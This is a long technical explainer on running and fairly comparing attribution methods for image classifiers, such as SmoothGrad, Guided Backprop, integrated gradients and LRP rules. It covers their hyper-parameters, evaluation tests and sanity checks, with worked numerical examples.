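# Comparing attribution methods fairly: toolboxes, default settings and hyper-parameter choice

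## What is an attribution method, and what has to be chosen before it can be run?

An attribution method scores each input feature of a machine-learning model for its part in one prediction. In an image classifier, the features are usually pixels, and software draws the scores as a heatmap over the picture. In a text classifier, the features are words, and in a model that assesses loan applications, they are the entries on the form. Researchers in explainable AI have proposed dozens of these methods over the past decade or so.

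One use of attribution methods is to catch a model that makes correct predictions for the wrong reason. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, describe two image classifiers that were about equally accurate on photographs of horses. Heatmaps showed that one, a deep neural network, responded to the outline of the animal, while the other relied mostly on a copyright tag that appeared on many of the horse pictures.

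A finding like that is reliable only if the heatmap is, and different methods often give different heatmaps for the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where identical orderings would give 1. Researchers therefore test methods against each other and publish rankings. Before they can do that, someone has to decide how to run each method, which involves more choices than the method's name suggests.

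### The notation

A classifier f takes an input x and produces one number for each class. The user picks the number to explain, such as the one for "horse". This number is the target score, written f(x) from here on. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines the attribution map as the attributions of all the features, arranged in the shape of the input. Many papers call this a "saliency map".

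Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, write an attribution method as a function A(f, x, H), where f is the model, x is the input and H is the set of hyper-parameters, the settings that the model and input don't fix and the user has to choose. The model and the image come close to determining the map for only a few methods, so leaving H out is misleading. Even simple methods involve a choice or two that are easy to miss. For example, the map in this formulation has one value per pixel, while a colour image has three numbers per pixel, so A must include a rule for turning three scores into one.

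### Three families of methods

The first family of methods uses gradients. The gradient of f at x is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measure how fast the target score changes when feature i changes slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train neural networks, computes them all in one backward pass. Sensitivity analysis takes the square or the absolute value of each derivative as the attribution. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many copies of the image, each with random noise added.

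Another family of methods uses backward propagation rules. These methods also move back from the output layer by layer, but they replace the ordinary derivative with a different rule. Guided Backprop lets only positive signals through at the network's rectifier units (ReLUs, which output zero for any negative input). Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) assigns the whole target score to the output neuron, divides it among the neurons of the layer below according to their contributions, and repeats this down to the input. The amount that reaches a neuron or feature is its relevance. If each layer preserves the total relevance, the relevances of the input features add up to f(x). Montavon and colleagues compare this to current flowing through an electrical circuit. Deep Taylor decomposition derives rules of this kind from a Taylor expansion at each neuron.

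The remaining methods perturb the input and don't need access to the model's internals. Occlusion, the simplest, slides a patch across the image and records how far the target score falls at each position. LIME switches off random groups of neighbouring pixels, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which is the average change in the score when a feature is added to the others, over all possible orders of adding them. A classifier can't run with a feature missing, so common implementations fill the gaps with values from a background dataset, as *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) describes. An exact calculation for a general model takes 2ᵈ evaluations for d features, which Sarpong and Commey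 consider infeasible beyond about 20 features. The values can be estimated by sampling instead, which adds settings that have to be chosen.

The families differ a good deal in cost. A gradient takes one backward pass, while Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, ran a network on 8,000 randomly masked copies of an image to get one map. (RISE is their own perturbation method; it averages the masks, weighted by the score that each masked image receives.)

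Other authors group the methods differently. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) divides them into methods that need the model's internals and methods that need only its inputs and outputs. Sarpong and Commey use four groups. No grouping separates the methods completely, because some become equivalent to others at particular settings. Ancona and colleagues proved that one common version of LRP equals gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, is LIME's regression with a particular weighting of the samples and no penalty on complexity. A table of results may therefore list the same calculation under two names, or use one name for several different calculations.

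### A linear example

Two attribution methods can give completely different results even on a model that is easy to understand, such as f(x) = x₁ + 3·x₂. At the input x = (10, 1), this model outputs 13.

| Attribution | x₁ | x₂ | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 1 | 3 | x₂ |
| Squared gradient (sensitivity analysis) | 1 | 9 | x₂ |
| Gradient times input | 10 | 3 | x₁ |
| Drop in f when the feature becomes 0 | 10 | 3 | x₁ |

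Every value in the table is correct. The gradient measures local change, and one more unit of x₂ raises f three times as much as one more unit of x₁. Gradient times input measures contribution, and 10 of the 13 points in the score came from x₁. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments. If a dollar in the first grows to $1.05 and a dollar in the second grows to $10, the next dollar should go into the second. But an investor who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second ends up with $115,000, of which $105,000 came from the first. For images, Montavon and colleagues describe the difference as one between asking "what makes this image more/less a car?" and asking "what makes this image a car?"

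A feature's contribution is always measured relative to a reference point. Here that point is (0, 0), so the attributions (10, 3) add up to f(x) − f(0, 0) = 13. If we measure from (9, 0) instead, x₁ contributes 1·(10 − 9) = 1 and x₂ contributes 3·(1 − 0) = 3, so x₂ again ranks above x₁. Papers usually call the reference point the baseline, but "replacement value" is clearer when it fills in for a removed feature.

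### Numerical settings and the random seed

Four kinds of choice come up often: numerical settings, the random seed, the handling of the output, and the test settings. All but the test settings affect the map itself.

Numerical settings include the number of noisy copies and the noise level in SmoothGrad, the patch size in occlusion, and the number of samples and the kernel width in LIME. The kernel width controls how quickly a sample's weight falls as the sample becomes less similar to the original input. LRP's rules and the replacement value must also be chosen, though these are not always numbers.

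In SmoothGrad, the number of noisy copies affects only the precision of the average, whose random error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of that number. Sarpong and Commey show that the plain average of the noisy gradients approximates the gradient of a blurred version of f, and the noise level σ sets the amount of blur. Maps made with a large and a small σ are therefore maps of different functions, and adding copies will not make one converge to the other.

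Like σ, a reference point has to be chosen before the method is run, and the choice affects the result. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f = x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), explained with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference point to the input. With the reference (0, 0), each feature gets ½. With (1, 0), x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1, because only x₂ differs between the reference and the input.

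Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault for an attribution map to depend on the method's hyper-parameters. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, list sensitivity to hyper-parameters as a separate property of explanations and hold that ideally a map would not depend on them. Sarpong and Commey in effect hold that dependence on a reference point is correct as long as the researcher states the point. Each position seems right for one kind of hyper-parameter. A map that changes with the number of samples has a defect, because it has not converged yet. Changing the reference point changes what the map measures, so a different map is not a sign of error.

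The random seed is the number from which a computer generates its random draws. Methods that sample, such as LIME, RISE, SmoothGrad and sampled versions of SHAP, depend on it. The plain gradient, gradient times input and LRP don't use random draws. The choice of seed is arbitrary, yet Bansal and colleagues found that changing only the seed can visibly change a LIME map.

### Handling the output

Some choices are so routine that papers mention them only in passing or specify them only in the code. They concern which score the method uses as its target and what it outputs as the map.

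Most classifiers first compute an unbounded score for each class, the logit, and then convert the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by means of a function called softmax. Either can be the target score. Sarpong and Commey define f as the logit, while Bansal and colleagues define it as the probability. Write z_k for the logit of class k and p_k for its probability. For a class c, the gradient of the probability is

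∂p_c/∂xᵢ = p_c · (∂z_c/∂xᵢ − Σₖ pₖ · ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ).

The sum in the bracket runs over all classes, so an explanation of the probability also depends on every competing class. Suppose "cat" and "dog" are the only classes, and a patch of fur raises both logits by the same amount. The patch then gets a positive attribution for the "cat" logit and zero for the "cat" probability. Both attributions are defensible, because fur is evidence for a cat but doesn't help tell a cat from a dog.

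Another choice is whether to keep the sign of the attributions. A negative attribution marks a feature that counts against the class. Taking absolute values or squares removes this information, which is why Ancona and colleagues left absolute-value gradient maps out of their comparison. The choice also changes the order of the features, which most tests use. A feature with an attribution of −5 may come last among signed scores and first among absolute ones.

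For colour images, the scores of the three colour channels must also be combined into one score per pixel. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, pooled the channels of their gradient maps with either the 2-norm (the square root of the sum of squares) or the largest absolute value, but added up the channels of their LRP maps. Suppose one pixel has channel scores (3, −3, 0) and another has (2, 2, 0). Addition gives 0 and 4, so the second pixel ranks higher. The 2-norm gives about 4.2 and 2.8, and the largest absolute value gives 3 and 2, so both rank the first pixel higher. Samek and colleagues reasonably count being able to add the channels as an advantage of LRP, since addition preserves evidence against the class. Still, when two maps are pooled in different ways, part of any difference between them may come from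 the pooling.

### The tests

Researchers have no true attribution map of a deep network to compare against, so they rely on indirect tests. Three of the four described here are faithfulness metrics, which score how well a map predicts the model's response when features change.

**Deletion** removes pixels from the image in order of attribution, highest first, and records the target score after each step. The result is the area under the curve of score against fraction removed. A small area is good because it means the score dropped sharply early on. Petsiuk and colleagues, who named the test, set removed pixels to zero.

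**Insertion** starts from an image with little or no information and restores the pixels in the same order, so here a large area is good. Petsiuk and colleagues start from a heavily blurred copy because a sharp-edged region on a plain canvas can mislead the classifier, which may mistake an oval region for a balloon. Bansal and colleagues describe the same test starting from an all-zero image.

**Pixel flipping** is an earlier method similar to deletion. It records f(x), removes the feature with the highest relevance, and repeats until no features are left. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) traces the name to small, almost black-and-white pictures of handwritten digits, in which removing a pixel meant inverting it. Samek and colleagues extended the procedure to regions of colour images.

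**Localization** compares the map with a human annotation of where the object is. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies inside the annotated box. Other versions measure the overlap between the top-scoring pixels and the object. A map that highlights the road under a car loses points even if the classifier recognised the car by the road, so Petsiuk and colleagues call localization merely a proxy.

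These tests need settings too. The user must choose how many pixels to remove at each step, what to replace them with, and whether the curve follows the predicted class or the true one. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), such tests are sensitive to all three choices. Some studies report their settings. For one of its faithfulness metrics, *VARSHAP* (2025) specifies 100 runs on subsets of six features, with either black or uniform replacement values. Others combine two tests into one score, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved that different replacement values can favour different methods, even when the model is linear.

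### What a published ranking compares

The results Petsiuk and colleagues published for RISE are a good example, partly because they state their settings. On the deletion test for ResNet-50, a standard image network, they report scores of 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME and 0.142 for occlusion, where lower is better. They ran RISE with 8,000 masks, a number they chose empirically for that network, and LIME with 1,000 samples, the value in its published code. They moved the 64 by 64 pixel occlusion window 8 pixels at a time.

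On a second network, VGG16, RISE ran with 4,000 masks and the gap to LIME narrowed, with RISE scoring 0.098 and LIME 0.101. The standard deviation of RISE over three runs was 0.0025, not much smaller than the gap. LIME also depends on a random seed, but its score comes without a standard deviation. The ResNet-50 result shows only that RISE with 8,000 masks beat LIME with 1,000 samples when deletion meant setting pixels to zero. To say that RISE beats LIME in general, one would need to know how LIME does with other numbers of samples, which the comparison doesn't include.

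Samek and colleagues faced the same difficulty three years earlier. They tested LRP at three settings taken from the paper that introduced it, "without having optimized the parameters". This protected them from the accusation of tuning the method they favoured, but left open how well any of the methods would have performed at its best. Sarpong and Commey go further and argue that when two methods disagree under different choices, the disagreement "reflects the choices, not the model". This is convincing for reference points and target scores, but less so for the number of samples, where one of the two maps may simply be the worse estimate. Either way, a ranking compares methods at particular settings, and the test used to rank them has its own settings.

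## How are sensitivity analysis, Guided Backprop and SmoothGrad run?

Sensitivity analysis, Guided Backprop, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all start from the gradient of the target score, but the user has to make different choices for each.

### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis computes the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ of a target score f with respect to each value xᵢ of the input x. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated this with a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, in which the size of each weight shows how important its pixel is. Very close to a given image, a deep network behaves like a linear model whose weights are the partial derivatives.

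A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 derivatives, three per pixel, with mixed signs, and these still have to be turned into a map. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and kept the largest of the three at each pixel. They also averaged the maps of ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image, a step that is easy to miss when repeating their work. Montavon and colleagues square the derivatives instead, so the attributions add up to ‖∇f‖², the squared length of the gradient, rather than to the score.

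Within a single channel, absolute values and squares put the pixels in the same order. Pooling the channels can change the order, even among rules that all discard the sign. Suppose pixel A has the derivatives (3, 0, 0) and pixel B has (2, 2, 0):

| Pooling rule | A | B | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest absolute value | 3 | 2 | A |
| Sum of absolute values | 3 | 4 | B |
| Sum of squares | 9 | 8 | A |

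Squaring also affects any test that uses the size of the attributions. One localization metric divides the attribution inside the object by the total attribution in the image. If the object is one pixel with attribution 3 and the background is three pixels with attribution 1 each, the metric gives 3/6, or 50%. After squaring, it gives 9/12, or 75%, although the model and the ranking of the pixels are the same.

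That metric comes from *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), which introduced a benchmark of computer-generated scenes with questions about the objects in them. The paper found no consensus on how to pool channels, so it tested ten rules and reported the best one for each method and metric. It also tested both the plain and the squared gradient. As a result, the comparison included up to twenty versions of sensitivity analysis, which supposedly has no hyper-parameters.

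Whether to keep the derivative's sign depends partly on the data. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note that MNIST's handwritten digits are always white on black, so a positive derivative consistently means evidence for the class. In photographs, a dark ball on a bright background gives negative derivatives and a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones. They found that taking absolute values produced clearer attribution maps for photographs.

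They also cap the attributions at the 99th percentile before drawing the heatmap, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the picture black. This is harmless in a picture, but the capped values shouldn't be used in a deletion test, because capping gives the top 500 or so pixels in a 224 by 224 map the same value, and the test then removes them in an arbitrary order.

### Guided Backprop

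Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced Guided Backprop to show which part of an image activates a particular neuron. To explain a class score, one runs it as follows:

1. Run the network forward on the image and record the input a of every ReLU.
2. Set the gradient to 1 at the target score and to 0 at all other outputs.
3. Go back through the convolutional and fully connected layers as in ordinary backpropagation.
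4. At each ReLU, let the gradient g that arrives from above through only if a > 0 and g > 0. Otherwise, pass on 0.
5. Read off the values at the input and pool the colour channels.

Ordinary backpropagation applies only the condition a > 0. The deconvnet, an older visualization method by Zeiler and Fergus, applies only g > 0. The four possible cases look like this:

| ReLU input a | Arriving gradient g | Backpropagation | Deconvnet | Guided Backprop |
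| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, Guided Backprop departs from the gradient by dropping signals from neurons that lower the score. Springenberg and colleagues state that the result is not a true gradient. Negative values can still appear in the final map, because a positive signal may pass through a negative weight in the first layer. The user therefore still has to decide how to handle signs and channels. DEEL's *Guided Backpropagation*, a documentation page for the Xplique library, lists minimum, mean, maximum, sum and no pooling as options.

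Guided Backprop can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. Take f(x) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) at the input (2, 1). The gradient is (1, −1), but Guided Backprop gives (1, 0) because it blocks the negative signal at the second ReLU. The function x₁ − x₂ has the same values for positive inputs but contains no ReLUs, so Guided Backprop gives (1, −1). The plain gradient meets the requirement that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) call implementation invariance in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which is that an attribution method should give equivalent networks identical attributions.

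The result of Guided Backprop also depends on how the programmer writes the ReLUs. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, attaches a function called a hook to each component of type `nn.ReLU`, and the hook zeroes the negative gradients. If the programmer instead calls ReLU as an ordinary function, the network makes the same predictions, but Captum has nothing to attach the hook to. According to its documentation, Captum does not override the gradients properly in this case. If every ReLU is called this way, the user gets the plain gradient under the name of Guided Backprop, without an error message. If only some are, the map mixes the two methods. Networks with other activation functions, such as GELU, have the same problem because Captum checks only for ReLUs. MONAI, a library for medical imaging, uses a replacement ReLU with both conditions written into its backward pass.

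### The weight-randomization test

Guided Backprop makes sharp, attractive maps, but there is evidence that they depend little on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and computed the maps again. In the cascading version, they started with the top layer and worked down until they had randomized the whole network. In another version, they randomized only one layer at a time. A map that stays the same after randomization is of little use for finding faults in the trained model.

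Adebayo and colleagues found that the Guided Backprop maps did not change in any of their networks or datasets, however many layers they randomized, whereas the gradient maps did change. They also ran an edge detector, which uses no model, and its output looked strikingly similar to some of the attribution maps, especially those from Guided Backprop and its variants.

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the maps used absolute or signed values. With absolute values, the outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks were randomized, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high. The correlation for signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Taking absolute values, which many papers treat as a matter of presentation, can therefore change whether a method passes or fails.

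Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomization test to rank methods, noting that it disagrees with faithfulness metrics. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy. By this measure, Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

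Part of their explanation is that the test rewards noise. Adebayo and colleagues had measured similarity partly with SSIM, an index that compares two images patch by patch. For patches A and B, one factor of SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole factor. A random map thus gets a nearly perfect score for "changing" when the weights change. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so they have an advantage that has nothing to do with how well they explain the model.

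The other part concerns what stays the same when only the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't respond to it either, so a correct map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomization. Strongly active neurons also tend to keep their influence. Binder and colleagues calculate that, under random weights, a weakly active group of neurons has at most about a 3% chance of overtaking a group of equal size whose activations are at least ten times as strong. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, randomizing one layer may hardly affect the output. When Binder and colleagues re-initialized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were still clearly correlated.

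Several of these researchers also developed LRP, which does poorly on the randomization test, but their argument about noise is mathematical and can be checked. They accept the test as a pass-or-fail check of whether random weights affect a map at all, and reject it only as a way to rank the methods that pass. Much of the case against Guided Backprop therefore still holds. The argument about lower layers doesn't apply once every layer is random, and Adebayo and colleagues saw no change in the Guided Backprop maps even then. Guided Backprop may do well with blurred patches because, in a photograph with one prominent object, a method that picks out that object will find the pixels that matter, whichever class it is supposed to explain. This would fit Smilkov and colleagues' observation that Guided Backprop was the weakest of their four methods at telling apart two objects of different classes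 in the same image.

Whether a method passes a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports tests on images that each contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted the relevant object and passed the check, giving visibly different maps for a random network.

Researchers still use the test, with changes. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies the cascading version to 565 images but replaces SSIM with the rank correlation of absolute values and a comparison of local edge directions, because of Binder and colleagues' critique. Noisy maps still have an advantage without SSIM, since two independent noise maps also have a rank correlation near zero.

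### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues began with the noisy look of gradient maps. They moved an image by an amount too small to see and found that the partial derivatives at a pixel swung sharply, while the network's classification stayed the same. A local average should therefore be more informative than the gradient at a single point:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) · Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), for k = 1, …, N.

N is the number of noisy copies, and each εₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for every copy and every input value. Smilkov and colleagues advise a σ of 10% to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest input value, and saw little further change in the maps beyond N = 50. They chose these values by eye, mainly on one network, Inception v3, and note that the best noise level depends on the image. They also leave open whether the speckle in a gradient map is an artefact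 or correctly shows that the network relies on scattered pixels, in which case smoothing hides that reliance.

If the derivative at some pixel varies across noisy copies with standard deviation s, the average over N independent copies has a standard error of s/√N. That is 0.45s for 5 copies and 0.14s for 50, a ratio of about 3.2. Some software uses far fewer than 50 copies by default. Halving the error that remains at 50 takes 200 copies, each with its own forward and backward pass. *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows an example on the VGG16 network in which the map settles at around 50 to 70 copies. The ranking of pixels may still be unsettled when the map looks settled, because two pixels whose true averages differ by only 0.1s can easily swap places at N = 50.

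The noise level sets how widely f is averaged over noisy versions of x, which can reverse the ranking of two features. Take f(x) = 0.2·x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − 1) at x₂ = 0. The derivative for x₁ is always 0.2. The derivative for x₂ is 1 when the noise lifts x₂ above 1 and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability that the noise exceeds 1. x₂ therefore ranks above x₁ only when the noise is strong enough to make this probability greater than 0.2.

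| Noise level σ | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (plain gradient) | 0.2 | 0 | x₁ |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 | x₁ |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.16 | x₁ |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.31 | x₂ |

These are the limits for infinitely many copies. A small change in x₂ has no effect on f but a large one does, so the user has to decide how large a change the explanation should cover.

Anyone who copies a noise level from a paper should check its units. Zhou and colleagues give −2.12 and 2.64 as the limits of ImageNet inputs after the usual rescaling, a range of 4.76. Noise of 20% of the range therefore means σ = 0.95 on rescaled inputs, but 0.2 on pixels between 0 and 1. Entering 0.2 for rescaled inputs adds noise of only about 4%. The range can also be taken from each image instead of the whole dataset. The CLEVR-XAI benchmark does this, so a low-contrast image gets less noise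 than it would with a fixed range.

Papers that cite Smilkov and colleagues give slightly different settings for SmoothGrad. Zhou and colleagues cite them for a noise level of 20%. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses 5% to 20% with about 50 noisy copies, based on its own experiments and the same paper.

With 20% noise, Zhou and colleagues found that 12.62% of the noisy pixel values fell outside the valid range for an image. They tested 1,000 ImageNet images with 50 noisy copies each, and every image was affected. They blame these values for much of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps. Their method, AdaptGrad, adds less noise to pixels whose values are closer to either limit of the range. By their formula, a pixel exactly at a limit gets no noise, so AdaptGrad avoids invalid values but smooths very dark and very bright areas less.

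With SmoothGrad, the user can remove the signs of the derivatives before or after averaging. If two copies give the derivatives 3 and −3 at a pixel, the plain average is 0, so SmoothGrad with plain averaging would leave the pixel blank. The average of the absolute values is 3, and the average of the squares is 9. A related method, VarGrad, uses the variance across the copies, which is also 9 here, so it would highlight the pixel.

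### Integrated gradients

Most comparisons also include integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues designed for a weakness of the plain gradient called saturation. Their example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only reason that the score is 1. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging over m points between the reference point x′ and the input x:

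IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1, …, m.

With enough steps, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this sum and raising m if it is off. In their experience, 20 to 300 steps bring it within 5%, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. In the example above, going from 0 to 2, the sum should be 1, and it is 0.8 with five steps and 0.96 with 25. The method uses no random draws, so repeated runs give the same result. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) compared different step counts against 300 steps on AlexNet and found 128 sufficient.

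The sum doesn't help in choosing the reference point x′, because it comes out right for any x′ once m is large enough. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing an input that scores near zero and contains no signal, and suggest a black image for object recognition. They also mention random noise, but expect black to give cleaner maps. A near-zero score alone isn't enough, because a picture of a microscope with tiny, deliberate changes could score zero for "elephant", and the microscope's features could then show up in the map.

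*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the integrated gradients formula into the distance xᵢ − x′ᵢ and the accumulated gradients. The distance explains a known problem with a black baseline. Black pixels have a distance of zero, so they get zero attribution even if the network uses them to recognise a black ball. With a white baseline, the same happens to white pixels. Zhou and colleagues list integrated gradients with black and with white baselines as two separate methods in their experiments, which is a sensible way to report it. An all-zero input is black only if the network's input format represents black as zero. Many image networks expect inputs with the average colour subtracted, and for them an all-zero input is a uniform image in that average colour.

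## How are LRP and Deep Taylor decomposition run, and which rules are recommended?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses a rule to divide each neuron's relevance among its inputs. Researchers have proposed several, and the user has to pick one for each layer. Results reported for "LRP" in two papers may therefore come from very different maps.

### The rules

A run of LRP has four steps:

1. Run the network forward on the image and record the activation of every neuron.
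2. Set the relevance of the chosen class's output neuron to its logit, and the relevance of all other outputs to 0.
3. Go back one layer at a time. Divide each neuron's relevance among its inputs by the rule for that layer, and add up what each input receives.
4. At the pixels, add up the relevances of the colour channels.

The whole run takes about as much computation as one gradient. Samek, Arras and colleagues note in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that step 2 can also start from another class, such as the true label when the network has made a mistake.

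In step 3, the contribution of input j to a neuron is zⱼ = aⱼ·wⱼ, the input's activation times the connecting weight. For example, a neuron might have three inputs with contributions 4, 2 and −1, which add up to 5, and a relevance R that is also 5. In the formulas below, z⁺ is z if positive and 0 otherwise, and z⁻ is z if negative and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | Relevance passed to input j | z = 4 | z = 2 | z = −1 |
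| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic (LRP-0 or LRP-z) | R · zⱼ / Σz | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| ε-rule, with ε = 1 | R · zⱼ / (Σz + ε) | 3.33 | 1.67 | −0.83 |
| γ-rule, with γ = 1 | R · (zⱼ + γzⱼ⁺) / Σ(z + γz⁺) | 3.64 | 1.82 | −0.45 |
| αβ-rule, α1β0 | R · zⱼ⁺ / Σz⁺ | 3.33 | 1.67 | 0 |
| αβ-rule, α2β1 | R · (2zⱼ⁺ / Σz⁺ − zⱼ⁻ / Σz⁻) | 6.67 | 3.33 | −5 |
| Flat | R / (number of inputs) | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

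When the contributions nearly cancel, the basic rule can pass on amounts much larger than the neuron's own relevance. Suppose the contributions are 4, 2 and −5.9, and the neuron's relevance is 0.1. The basic rule then passes on 4, 2 and −5.9, which are up to 59 times that relevance. With ε = 1, these amounts shrink to 0.36, 0.18 and −0.54. (If Σz is negative, the rule subtracts ε instead of adding it.) The strongly active neuron in the table loses only a sixth of its relevance, passing on 4.17 of its 5 units. Because of such losses, the ε-rule doesn't conserve relevance exactly. Users normally set ε far below 1.

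The γ-rule multiplies the positive contributions by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance among the inputs. At γ = 0 it is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches α1β0, which ignores negative contributions.

The αβ-rule distributes relevance separately over the positive and negative contributions. Under α2β1, the third input gets −5, equal in size to the neuron's whole relevance, even though its negative contribution was small. The three amounts still add up to 5, but their absolute values add up to 15.

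Papers write this rule with two sign conventions. Montavon and colleagues put a minus sign before β and require α − β = 1. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) uses a plus sign and requires α + β = 1, so α = 2 and β = 1 in the first convention become α = 2 and β = −1 in the second. A user who enters α = 2 and β = 1 into the formula with the plus sign gets relevances of 6.67, 3.33 and +5. The total relevance at that layer triples, and an input that counted against the neuron appears to support it.

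The first layer often gets its own rule because pixels, unlike the outputs of a ReLU, have both a lower and an upper limit. The bounded-input rule, or zᴮ-rule, replaces the contribution xᵢwᵢ of pixel i with

xᵢwᵢ − lᵢwᵢ⁺ − hᵢwᵢ⁻,

where lᵢ and hᵢ are the lowest and highest values that the pixel can take. It then divides the relevance in proportion to these amounts, which are never negative. Take a black pixel with x = 0, l = 0, h = 1 and a weight of −2. Its contribution under the basic rule is 0, but the zᴮ-rule gives 0 − 0 + 2 = 2, because a brighter pixel would have lowered the neuron's activation. LRP can thus credit a network for recognising a black ball, which integrated gradients with a black reference point cannot. The limits have to be in the units that the network receives, so for rescaled images l is the rescaled value of black. For inputs without limits, the w²-rule divides the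 relevance in proportion to the squared weights.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

The early LRP rules were heuristics. Deep Taylor decomposition provides a derivation for several of them. It uses the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by a linear one. If that point is a root, where the function equals 0, the terms of the expansion divide the function's value among the inputs. Finding a sensible root for a whole deep network is difficult, so the method expands one neuron at a time:

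1. Treat the neuron's relevance as its activation times a positive constant c, so that R = c · max(0, Σz + b), where b is the neuron's bias.
2. Choose a root point, meaning a set of changed inputs at which the activation just reaches 0.
3. Give each input c times the amount by which its contribution falls between the real input and the root point.

A ReLU neuron is linear as long as it is active, so the expansion leaves no error at this step.

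Each way of choosing the root gives a different rule. In the example, take c = 1 and b = 0, so that the contributions 4, 2 and −1 have to fall from a total of 5 to 0. Shrinking only the positive contributions gives the α1β0 rule. At a sixth of their size they are 0.67 and 0.33, which together cancel the −1, and the rule assigns the amounts they have dropped by, 3.33 and 1.67. Shrinking all three contributions to 0 gives the basic rule. Shrinking the positive ones at twice the rate of the negative one gives the γ-rule with γ = 1. The ε-rule with ε = 1 shrinks all three to a sixth of their size, which is just short of the root, and discards the remaining total of 0.83 as relevance.

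These root points are similar to the reference point in integrated gradients, and the choice among them is likewise open. Samek, Arras and colleagues argue for roots close to the real activations. The basic rule's root is the all-zero input, which in their view is so far from the data that it brings irrelevant factors into the explanation. The zᴮ-rule and the w²-rule come from the same procedure with a different search region for the root. The α2β1 and flat rules have no such derivation.

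The derivation of α1β0 assumes that activations are never negative, that biases are zero or negative, and that c stays roughly constant when the inputs change. Montavon and colleagues recommend forcing the biases to be zero or negative during training, but that doesn't help explain a network that is already trained. They argue informally that c is roughly constant because it depends on any one activation only through two nested sums, which dilute that activation's influence. So the theory makes some rules more plausible than others, but it doesn't show that any of them is best for a given network.

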